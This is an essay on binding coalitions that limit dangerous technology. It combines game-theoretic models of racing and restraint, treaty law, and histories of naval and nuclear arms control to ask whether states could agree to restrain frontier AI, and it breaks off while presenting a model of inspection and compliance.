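# Binding coalitions that restrict their members' development of dangerous technology

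## What is a binding coalition, and why would anyone join one?

A binding coalition is a group of states or firms that choose to join and are then obliged to one another to keep to a common limit on what each may develop. The best-known cases come from arms control. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed in Washington to cap their battleships, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of missiles. Researchers, campaigners and, in 2026, the heads of some AI companies have debated whether a similar arrangement could hold back frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

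### Choice before entry, obligation after it

Entry is voluntary, so a government that dislikes the limit can stay out. Once a government joins, exceeding the limit is a breach that gives the other members a claim against it. Several arrangements look similar but lack either voluntary entry or a binding limit.

A unilateral pledge involves only one party. China, for example, can drop its official policy of never using nuclear weapons first without breaking an agreement, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that the country's recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on that policy. A non-binding declaration has many parties but imposes no obligation. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*), but none accepted a limit by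 signing. Terms dictated by a victor do impose an obligation, but the defeated side has no choice about accepting it. Examples in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, include Rome's disarmament of Carthage and the restrictions on Germany in the Treaty of Versailles.

Choice and imposition can be hard to tell apart. The same article describes the United States and Great Britain as imposing a 10-to-6 ratio in naval strength on Japan between the wars, although Japan negotiated and signed the agreement. Unlike Germany in 1919, Japan could have refused and kept building, though not without consequences.

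### What members can limit

The common limit is a capability restriction, which caps what a member is able to do. A rule on use, such as "never strike first", governs what a member does with the capabilities it has. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws a related distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Nations could agree not to build AGI at all, which would be a capability restriction, or they could require safety tests and monitoring without capping capability.

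Members can restrict quite different things:

- **Numbers.** The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited how many battleships each signatory could keep.
- **Types.** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
- **Tests.** The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and leaves underground tests alone.
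- **Inputs.** The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets each member hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, precursors included. Many AI proposals would cap training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.
- **Research.** The Council of Europe's biomedicine convention of 1997 forbids its members to create human embryos for research.
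- **Pace.** The Washington signatories also agreed to a ten-year holiday in building new battleships, with some exceptions.

Members can join for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims. People who blame war on the arms industry and its allies want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and those who blame particular aggressive states want an advantage over them. The article argues that successful agreements have usually served several of these aims at once, and its main case is the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. Joining is easier to explain by this mix of aims than by shared idealism, but the mix doesn't explain why a member would keep its word after joining.

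### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can describe the problem compactly. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or restrain themselves, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are the payoffs for each outcome, with A's first.

**The prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
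| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

Trusting the other side does not make restraint the better choice. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is larger for every value of *p*. An informal promise doesn't help either, since each side still earns 5 instead of 3 by breaking its word while the other keeps it. The members would have to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty that reduces a racer's payoff by more than 2, or by playing repeatedly so that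 each side can retaliate if the other cheats.

**The assurance game**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A still does better by racing (1 against 0). But if B restrains, A now does better by restraining too (4 against 3). Game theorists also call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, because in either one neither side gains by being the only one to switch.

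Which outcome the rivals reach depends on what they expect of each other. With *p* again as the probability that B restrains:

- restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2*p* + 1, that is, when *p* is above one half. So A and B will each choose restraint only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to choose it.

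The threshold depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman, who hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone. The same calculation puts the threshold at one in nine. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, because when the good outcome is much better than the bad one, even modest confidence in the other side's restraint is enough. This conclusion depends on how large a gap they assume between the two outcomes.

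### Would the winner be glad to have won?

The tables differ in whether a player does better by racing alone than by joint restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the sole racer gets 5, which it prefers to the result of joint restraint. In the assurance game, it wins the race but gets only 3, and would have preferred that nobody raced.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) expresses this as a condition. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance, below one half, that a cautious country beats a hurrying rival, and *c* the loss to each country if either hurries. The rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and in an assurance game when it is smaller. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, for example, hurrying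 alone raises a country's expected winnings by 2 before subtracting *c*, so joint caution is stable if *c* is above 2. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* became a standard statement of the case for racing, is less optimistic. He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, and that the temptation to break out of a treaty will be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb and never fire it, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so a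 state that held back has nothing to retaliate with. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both men and answers them with a short model.

Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the size of the loss if the winner loses control of it, and *q* the chance of that happening. If joint restraint is worth zero, racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is worse than restraint when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the temptation to cheat arises when the rival has already stopped.

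This is a good reply to Ash about which game the racers are playing, but his fear still applies to how much trust restraint requires. On the post's assumptions (losing hurts as much as winning helps, and two racers have even chances), restraint pays only if the rival restrains with probability above (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 100% at *q* = 10% and about 44% at *q* = 20%. With *q* just above 10%, an agreement is therefore possible in theory, but each side would need to be almost certain of the other, so a mere rumour of cheating would end it.

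Roussel and colleagues show a similar pattern with a richer model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and rivals may differ in strength. In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is feasible, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each would stop even if the other kept going, so a treaty would add little. If the winner's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8, so a smaller prize leaves more room for agreement. When rivals are unequal, the leader may be content to pause while the laggard sees an opportunity and races. A promise of mutual restraint alone gives that laggard no reason to join.

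Governments' beliefs about the dangers of racing matter more than the actual dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give three reasons why racing could end badly even for a confident state: a rival may overtake it, the race may provoke a war, and humanity may lose control of what it builds. They also quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which reflects the logic of a prisoner's dilemma. They write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

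Roussel and colleagues read the surveys, open letters and safety institutes that have appeared since 2023 as signs that perceived harms are rising. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Expressing concern also doesn't commit anyone to restraint. A state can sincerely fear catastrophe and still race if it expects its rival to build the technology anyway. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China builds one if America abstains. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

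### What treaty law supplies

States that want to make their restraint obligatory write a treaty. The main rules for treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or an "accord" can be a treaty if the parties meant it to bind them.

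A binding coalition depends on its members' consent. A state usually consents to a treaty by ratification, which the United Nations text defines as the act by which a state establishes internationally that it accepts the treaty as binding. Where a treaty calls for ratification, signing it is not enough. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, and the country has never become a member. As the legal commentary *Article 34* explains, a treaty generally neither harms nor benefits states that have not agreed to it. Article 52, in the text that AALCO (the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization) reproduces, makes a treaty void if one side obtained consent to it by threat or use of force contrary to the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure.

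Once a state has consented to a treaty, it must keep it. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept", and the convention's preamble describes it as universally recognised. But no world police force enforces it. The International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision.

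So a treaty does not by itself turn the first table into the second. It defines the limit precisely enough for everyone to recognise a breach and gives the other members lawful grounds to respond, but they have to respond themselves. Katzke and Futerman argue that although a public commitment stakes a state's credibility, no realistic commitment can shift the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at risk. Firms cannot join treaties between states, so they have to bind themselves through contracts or national law, which courts can enforce.

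### Three tests

A coalition that limits dangerous technology must keep its members under the limit. In an assurance game, this means members have to convince each other that they are complying, while in a prisoner's dilemma they have to ensure that anyone who breaks the limit ends up worse off. The coalition's benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks. Members give up whatever the technology would have brought them, possibly including medicines and economic growth, and inspectors who confirm compliance may learn military secrets.

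A coalition must also be legitimate, which is separate from being effective. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage over their own country, and that its citizens' liberties would depend on those few people's goodwill. A coalition strong enough to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would also hold a great deal of power. It would replace one form of domination with another if it could interfere with members and outsiders at will without answering to any of them.

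## Have rival powers given up weapons they wanted, and at what cost?

Rival great powers have several times agreed to hold fewer of the weapons they valued most. Three of these arrangements lasted long enough to judge: the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, the American and Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defence, and the nuclear reductions that began with a treaty in 1991 and whose last legal limit ended on 5 February 2026. Each saved its members some money, but members scrapped weapons they had already paid for, and some had to host inspectors. Members also shifted part of their competition to weapons the treaties didn't cover, which is known as displaced competition. They could also feel safer than they were.

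### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the battleship was the measure of naval power, and the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning bigger ones. Britain was in a severe economic downturn and owed war debts to the United States. Its leaders feared that the Americans would outbuild them unless Britain accepted "overwhelming expenditure", a phrase quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan also had reason to accept a limit on its fleet. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return, making it less of a threat in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

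The five signatories limited the total tonnage of their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The official text, which the British foreign ministry (FCDO) publishes, sets ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. At that size, the ceilings allowed fifteen ships each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

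To get this far, the diplomats reduced the admirals to technical advisers (U.S. Naval Institute). The Japanese disliked the ratio and refused to scrap their new battleship *Mutsu*. Under the compromise, Japan kept the ship, the United States finished two that were over 90% complete, and Britain was allowed to build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). The United States also promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this as a real gain for Japan, because without a strong American base nearby, a fleet with six-tenths of the American tonnage had a substantial advantage in its own waters.

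Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of slides from a naval wargaming publisher, puts the scrapping at over 1.6 million tons, nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons that the five ceilings allowed in total. This tonnage overstates the loss of fighting power. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 28 American, 30 British and 13 Japanese ships scrapped under the treaties and describes many of them as obsolete. Other counts differ, partly because some include ships that were unfinished or only planned.

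The rivalry then moved to smaller ships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. Article XI, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, limited every warship other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons. All five navies treated that maximum as a target and were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with the largest guns the treaty permitted.

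This new contest set the two friendliest members, the United States and Britain, against each other. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927, and Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, says Anglo-American relations reached a nadir that year. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until a conference in London in 1930. They also extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

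The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in a handful of well-known yards, but foreigners could not weigh a finished ship. Several Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists Japan and Germany among the states that cheated on their naval commitments.

The US Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty strength until 1934. American bases in the Philippines and on Guam still had weak defences when Japan attacked in December 1941. The ban on fortifying them had expired five years earlier, so the treaty explains only part of that weakness.

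Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a successor treaty that capped the size of ships and the calibre of their guns but not total tonnage. The three largest navies began no new battleships from the start of 1923 to the end of 1936, but any estimate of the money saved depends on how many of the cancelled ships the governments would have finished.

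### Missile defences and launchers, 1972 to 2002

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), designed to shoot down incoming warheads. Supporters of limits considered these defences dangerous because a country with good ones might strike first, counting on them to stop the few enemy missiles that survived, and because its rival would build more missiles to get through. President Lyndon Johnson also wanted to avoid the cost of an ABM race. He feared conservatives would punish him for holding back alone, so he proposed a joint limit. The Soviets at first refused, and by the time they agreed to talk he was about to leave office.

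His successor, Richard Nixon, wanted the weapon. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build. In 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country. The Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

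That vote changed the Pentagon's position. If Congress would pay for only two sites, Laird and Packard preferred a treaty that held the Soviets to about the same number. In April 1970 the United States proposed very low limits, and Moscow accepted the idea at once. Laird and Packard regretted the offer when Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, and American negotiators spent much of 1971 seeking a four-to-one and then a two-to-one advantage. Nixon eventually decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, and they later cut the limit to one.

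The ABM Treaty restricted development as well as deployment, but only partly. Both sides could test conventional ABM components at agreed ranges and do research on "exotic" technologies, but they could not test or deploy the exotic ones. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a breach. The Pentagon accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep more freedom to develop its own systems.

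The same negotiations, known as SALT I, also produced a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. It froze the number of land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Both governments could count silos from space but couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement didn't limit the number of warheads.

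This omission mattered because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the mid-1970s the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, which could carry three warheads each, and 504 single-warhead missiles. Its 1,054 launchers could therefore hold 2,154 warheads, twice as many as before, without new silos. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the same years. At the height of the Cold War each side had around 12,000 warheads aimed at the other, according to the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller in NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026).

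This build-up began before SALT I, as the Americans had deployed their first missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, but the agreement directed more money and talent towards warheads. Putting several warheads on each missile made a crisis more dangerous because it gave an advantage to the side that fired first. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up at least one missile for every missile it destroys. With three warheads, a single missile can in principle destroy three enemy missiles in their silos.

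The other costs were low. Both countries monitored the agreements mainly with satellites they would have flown anyway, and they scrapped relatively little. The United States finished a single ABM site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months. Any false confidence the agreements created is harder to assess. The freeze on launchers could look like an end to the arms race while the number of warheads was climbing. American officials also disagreed about what they had signed. The State Department and the arms control agency saw a lasting ban on a destabilising weapon, while the Pentagon saw a pause that would hold back the Soviets until Congress was willing to provide more money.

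In the long run, the Pentagon's reading proved more accurate. The Reagan administration tested the limits of the ABM Treaty in the 1980s. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. In the thirty years before that, neither side had deployed a nationwide missile defence.

### Warheads, 1991 to 2026

START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. It capped each side at 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Its successor, START II, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect, and Russia renounced it the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

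New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, set the lowest limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The United States and Russia had both met these limits by February 2018.

To meet the New START limits, the United States converted some weapons so that they could no longer deliver nuclear warheads, instead of destroying them. Russia objected that the United States had illegitimately removed 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers from the count and, with a few other items, was 101 over the limit, according to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), a Russian state media account. Conversion costs less than building replacements later, but the other side has to trust that nobody will reverse it.

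New START also required far more inspection than the earlier agreements. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year to the other's missile, bomber and submarine bases. Over the life of the treaty, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications of weapons movements and other changes, NPR reports, or about 1,700 a year. Inspection on this scale takes up staff and interrupts work at bases. In return, each government got details about the other's forces that satellites alone could not provide.

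The limits covered neither short-range nuclear weapons nor warheads in storage. Experts estimate that each country has about 4,000 warheads, of which some 1,700 are deployed, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). More than half of each stockpile was therefore outside the main limit, and both countries could load some of the stored warheads onto existing missiles. The estimate for deployed warheads is higher than the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. China was outside the treaty and is projected to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

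The agreement's limits also became harder to verify in its final years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and it soon stopped sending the required data. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but for the agreement's last three years each had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was doing so.

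New START could not be extended again, so keeping its limits after February 2026 required a new political decision. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if Washington did the same, but the Trump administration never formally accepted. When the treaty expired on 5 February, President Trump called it badly negotiated and "grossly violated" and asked for a new one. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, citing China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's security council, replied that there would never be a treaty on such terms. Russia wants any wider agreement to include Britain and France.

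Russia and the United States may have agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Lewis and Stein (2026) mention this reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week. Nothing public came of it. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had blamed the failure to extend the treaty on Washington's wish to keep its capacity to expand its arsenal, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

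On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

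### Costs and savings side by side

| | Washington system, 1922–36 | SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | START I to New START, 1991–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons scrapped** | Over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, many of them old | Few; mostly weapons never built | Many missiles, bombers and submarines; some warheads went into storage |
| **Inspection** | None | Little extra cost, since both sides already had satellites | Up to 18 visits a year and over 25,000 notifications under New START |
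| **Displaced competition** | Cruisers of about 10,000 tons | Multiple warheads on each missile | Short-range and stored warheads stayed outside the limits |
| **False confidence** | Overweight Japanese cruisers; a US fleet below treaty strength | A freeze on launchers while warheads multiplied | Three years of promised limits without inspections or full data |
| **Savings** | No new battleships begun by the three largest navies from 1923 to 1936 | No nationwide missile defences for thirty years | Deployed warheads cut from about 12,000 a side to 1,550; smaller forces to maintain |

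Shifting the arms race to other weapons did the most damage after the 1972 agreements. The naval powers wasted money on a cruiser race, but cruisers cost less than battleships, so they probably still saved money overall. Multiple warheads gave each superpower a stronger reason to fear a first strike, the danger that the limits on missile defence were supposed to reduce.

In both cases the negotiators limited what was easiest to count, and the rivals then competed more in the weapons left out. Closing the gap took eight years for cruisers and nineteen for warheads, not counting a 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified. A fast-moving technology might not allow that much time to close such gaps.

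### Has a great power ever gone without?

These agreements left every member with some of the weapons in question. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that this was not a coincidence. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when no other weapon could readily do the same job. If they are right, arms control precedents give little reason to hope that states will forgo a technology they consider decisive.

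They explain each of the apparent exceptions. The powers could ban biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned deploying nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them, and few people at the time thought they would be useful there. The ABM Treaty limited a defence that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once the technology began to look workable.

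Older history also offers some support. In 1899 the powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons were hard to steer. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and several of the leading military states, including France and Germany, declined to renew the ban. The nuclear powers that joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty kept testing underground.

The Washington treaty of 1922 is the best example of great powers restraining a powerful technology without a ready substitute. Most admirals then thought that only a battleship could defeat another battleship. Aircraft carriers were experimental, and submarines could sink merchant ships but could not replace a battle fleet. The signatories still scrapped ships, stopped building new ones and capped the size of any replacement, which restricted design as well as numbers. However, none of them gave up battleships altogether.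 Britain and the United States kept equal fleets, and Japan kept enough ships to feel safe near home.

Nuclear weapons had no substitute, yet the United States and Russia cut their deployed warheads by nearly nine-tenths from the Cold War peak. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by diminishing returns. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, one more warhead adds little to its security, so it can trade some away. The cuts applied to deployed warheads, and both countries kept designing new missiles. This explanation is sound, but the cuts still show that a limit can be deep, verified and long-lasting even when no substitute exists.

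The claim that states give up only weak or replaceable weapons is more fairly tested by what governments believed when they signed. If we can call any abandoned weapon weak or replaceable in hindsight, nothing could count against the claim. Though ABMs are easy to dismiss now, Laird and Packard thought that they would work and that America would lead. The ABM Treaty is therefore a partial counterexample, since part of the American government valued the weapon it was giving up, though it also had its nuclear deterrent to fall back on.

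Great powers have agreed to hold less of a technology they considered vital, but there is no clear case in which they agreed to go entirely without one they could not replace. There are few cases, so this is weak evidence that they never could. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made proposals of this kind at Reykjavík in 1986.

For AI, they say, much depends on whether the incentive to take risks falls as systems improve. The superpowers reached a point where they felt they had enough warheads, but states will not reach such a point with AI if a more capable system always brings a large advantage.

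### Do treaties bind only when nobody needs them?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between states that have little need of it, because states that might fight each other are too hostile to agree. Other critics, cited in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, say that negotiations merely ratify the existing balance of power.

The United States may have given up weapons it was not going to get anyway. Congress was reluctant to pay for a huge navy after the First World War, and in 1969 it nearly refused to pay for the Safeguard missile defence system. Each arrangement also ended when a major member wanted something it ruled out. Japan wanted parity at sea, the George W. Bush administration wanted missile defences, and the Trump administration wanted a treaty that took account of China.

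One way to test the argument is to look at what members did after a limit ended. If they had never wanted more than the treaty allowed, their behavior should have changed little.

By the end of 1936, the naval treaties were clearly keeping the powers from building battleships they wanted. Britain laid down two on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties lapsed, and Japan and the United States began new ones later that year. Political tensions in Europe and Asia had grown much worse by then, so this does not prove that the powers would have raced to build throughout the 1920s.

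The result for missile defence is mixed. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. But it had built them to protect the whole country and had added defences at sea, both of which the treaty had prohibited. The treaty had therefore prevented some defences, though perhaps not the enormous system that both sides feared in 1969.

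It is too early to judge New START. In September 2022, in the last full exchange of data before the suspension, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and the United States declared 1,420. The treaty seems to have been shaping Russia's plans, though the United States appears to have had some slack. The arms control experts NPR interviewed did not expect an arms race immediately after the treaty expired, but they thought one could develop over time.

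An agreement can be valuable to a state even if it hardly changes that state's own plans, because it also restrains the other side. The sceptics also overlook this benefit. In the clearest example, Laird expected in 1969 that Congress would stop him from building more than two sites, so he sought a treaty that would stop the Soviets as well.

### When adversaries reach agreement

If friendship and open hostility both make treaties unlikely, treaties should appear between states whose relations fall somewhere between the two. Vaynman (2026) develops this idea in *Enemies in Agreement*, using case studies that include American-Soviet, Indian-Pakistani and Israeli-Egyptian relations, and a new catalogue of arms control agreements. She counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes imposed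 terms such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the number of freely chosen agreements is smaller.

Vaynman argues that adversaries are more likely to agree when they become less certain about each other. In her account, this uncertainty comes mainly from domestic upheaval: a new leader, a change of cabinet or serious public unrest. These events make foreign governments doubt their earlier judgements, even if they can't tell whether the change will be for better or worse.

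States that had trusted each other informally now begin to *hedge* by writing down an agreement with light monitoring, while states that had expected to be cheated may take a *risk* on an agreement, but only with intrusive inspection.

An invented example shows why the middle matters. Suppose a state gains 6 from mutual restraint. If the other side cheats, the state loses 10 without inspection but only 2 with it, because inspectors catch the cheating early. Inspection lowers the agreement's value by 1. If *p* is the chance that the other side will cheat, the agreement is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 10*p* without inspection and 6(1 − *p*) − 2*p* − 1 with it.

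- At *p* = 0.9, the results are −8.4 without inspection and −2.2 with it, so the state signs nothing.
- At *p* = 0.5, they are −2 and 1, so it signs an agreement only if there is inspection.
- At *p* = 0.1, they are 4.4 and 4.2, so inspection isn't worth its price.

A state can sign an arms treaty with a rival it does not fully trust if it has gone from being nearly certain that the rival will cheat to being unsure, and has some way to limit the damage from cheating. In September 1987 American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leadership meant to cooperate, and three months later the two countries signed the INF Treaty.

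The cases in this section fit Vaynman's theory unevenly. In 1921 the United States had a new president, and an assassin killed Japan's prime minister days before the Washington conference opened. The former wartime partners then signed a treaty without inspectors, which looks like hedging. START I was signed less than three weeks before the attempted coup against Gorbachev, and it had the intrusive inspections one would expect of rivals taking a risk. The 1972 agreements fit less well, since Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union for eight years and Nixon was in his fourth year as president. Vaynman allows, however, that states can also reach agreement in stable times.

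Her theory does not by itself refute the sceptics, because she assumes that mutual restraint can bring gains and expressly leaves aside the dispute over whether it does. Upheaval raises the odds of an arms control agreement but is not sufficient for one, since governments change hands far more often than they sign such agreements.

If she is right, though, negotiators should not wait for a friendly government on the other side. Putin has dominated Russian politics since 2000 and Xi has led China since 2012, long enough for their rivals to form fixed views of them. A new leader in Moscow or Beijing could create an opening for new nuclear limits even if nobody in Washington knew what that leader wanted.

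## How can members tell whether the others comply?

Members of a coalition can watch one another from outside, using satellites, spies and published records, or they can admit each other's inspectors. Outside observation was enough for the limits on battleships and missile launchers, but many other technologies are too small, or look too much like civilian goods, to be monitored this way. Inspectors can get close enough to verify compliance, but the same access may expose secrets that would help an enemy in a war. This problem is called the transparency-security trade-off.

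Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Rivals could both save money by negotiating the result that an arms race would have produced. The usual explanation for why they don't is that they fear secret cheating. A state can dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

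### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much?

The model has two states, A and B, and A wants to know whether B is secretly arming itself. In each round, A either ends the game by resorting to war or an arms race, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to take the offer, and then whether to invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds within the round with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B admits monitors. If it succeeds, everybody can see that B is stronger, and A has to concede more.

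Without an agreement, B stays closed to monitors and arms. A may put up with this, or it may fight or build up its own forces before B gets stronger. An agreement spares both sides these costs. The saving, *S*, is the most that A can offer B for complying, and B loses it if a breach comes to light. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, B complies when

*S* × [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] ≥ *λG* − *k*

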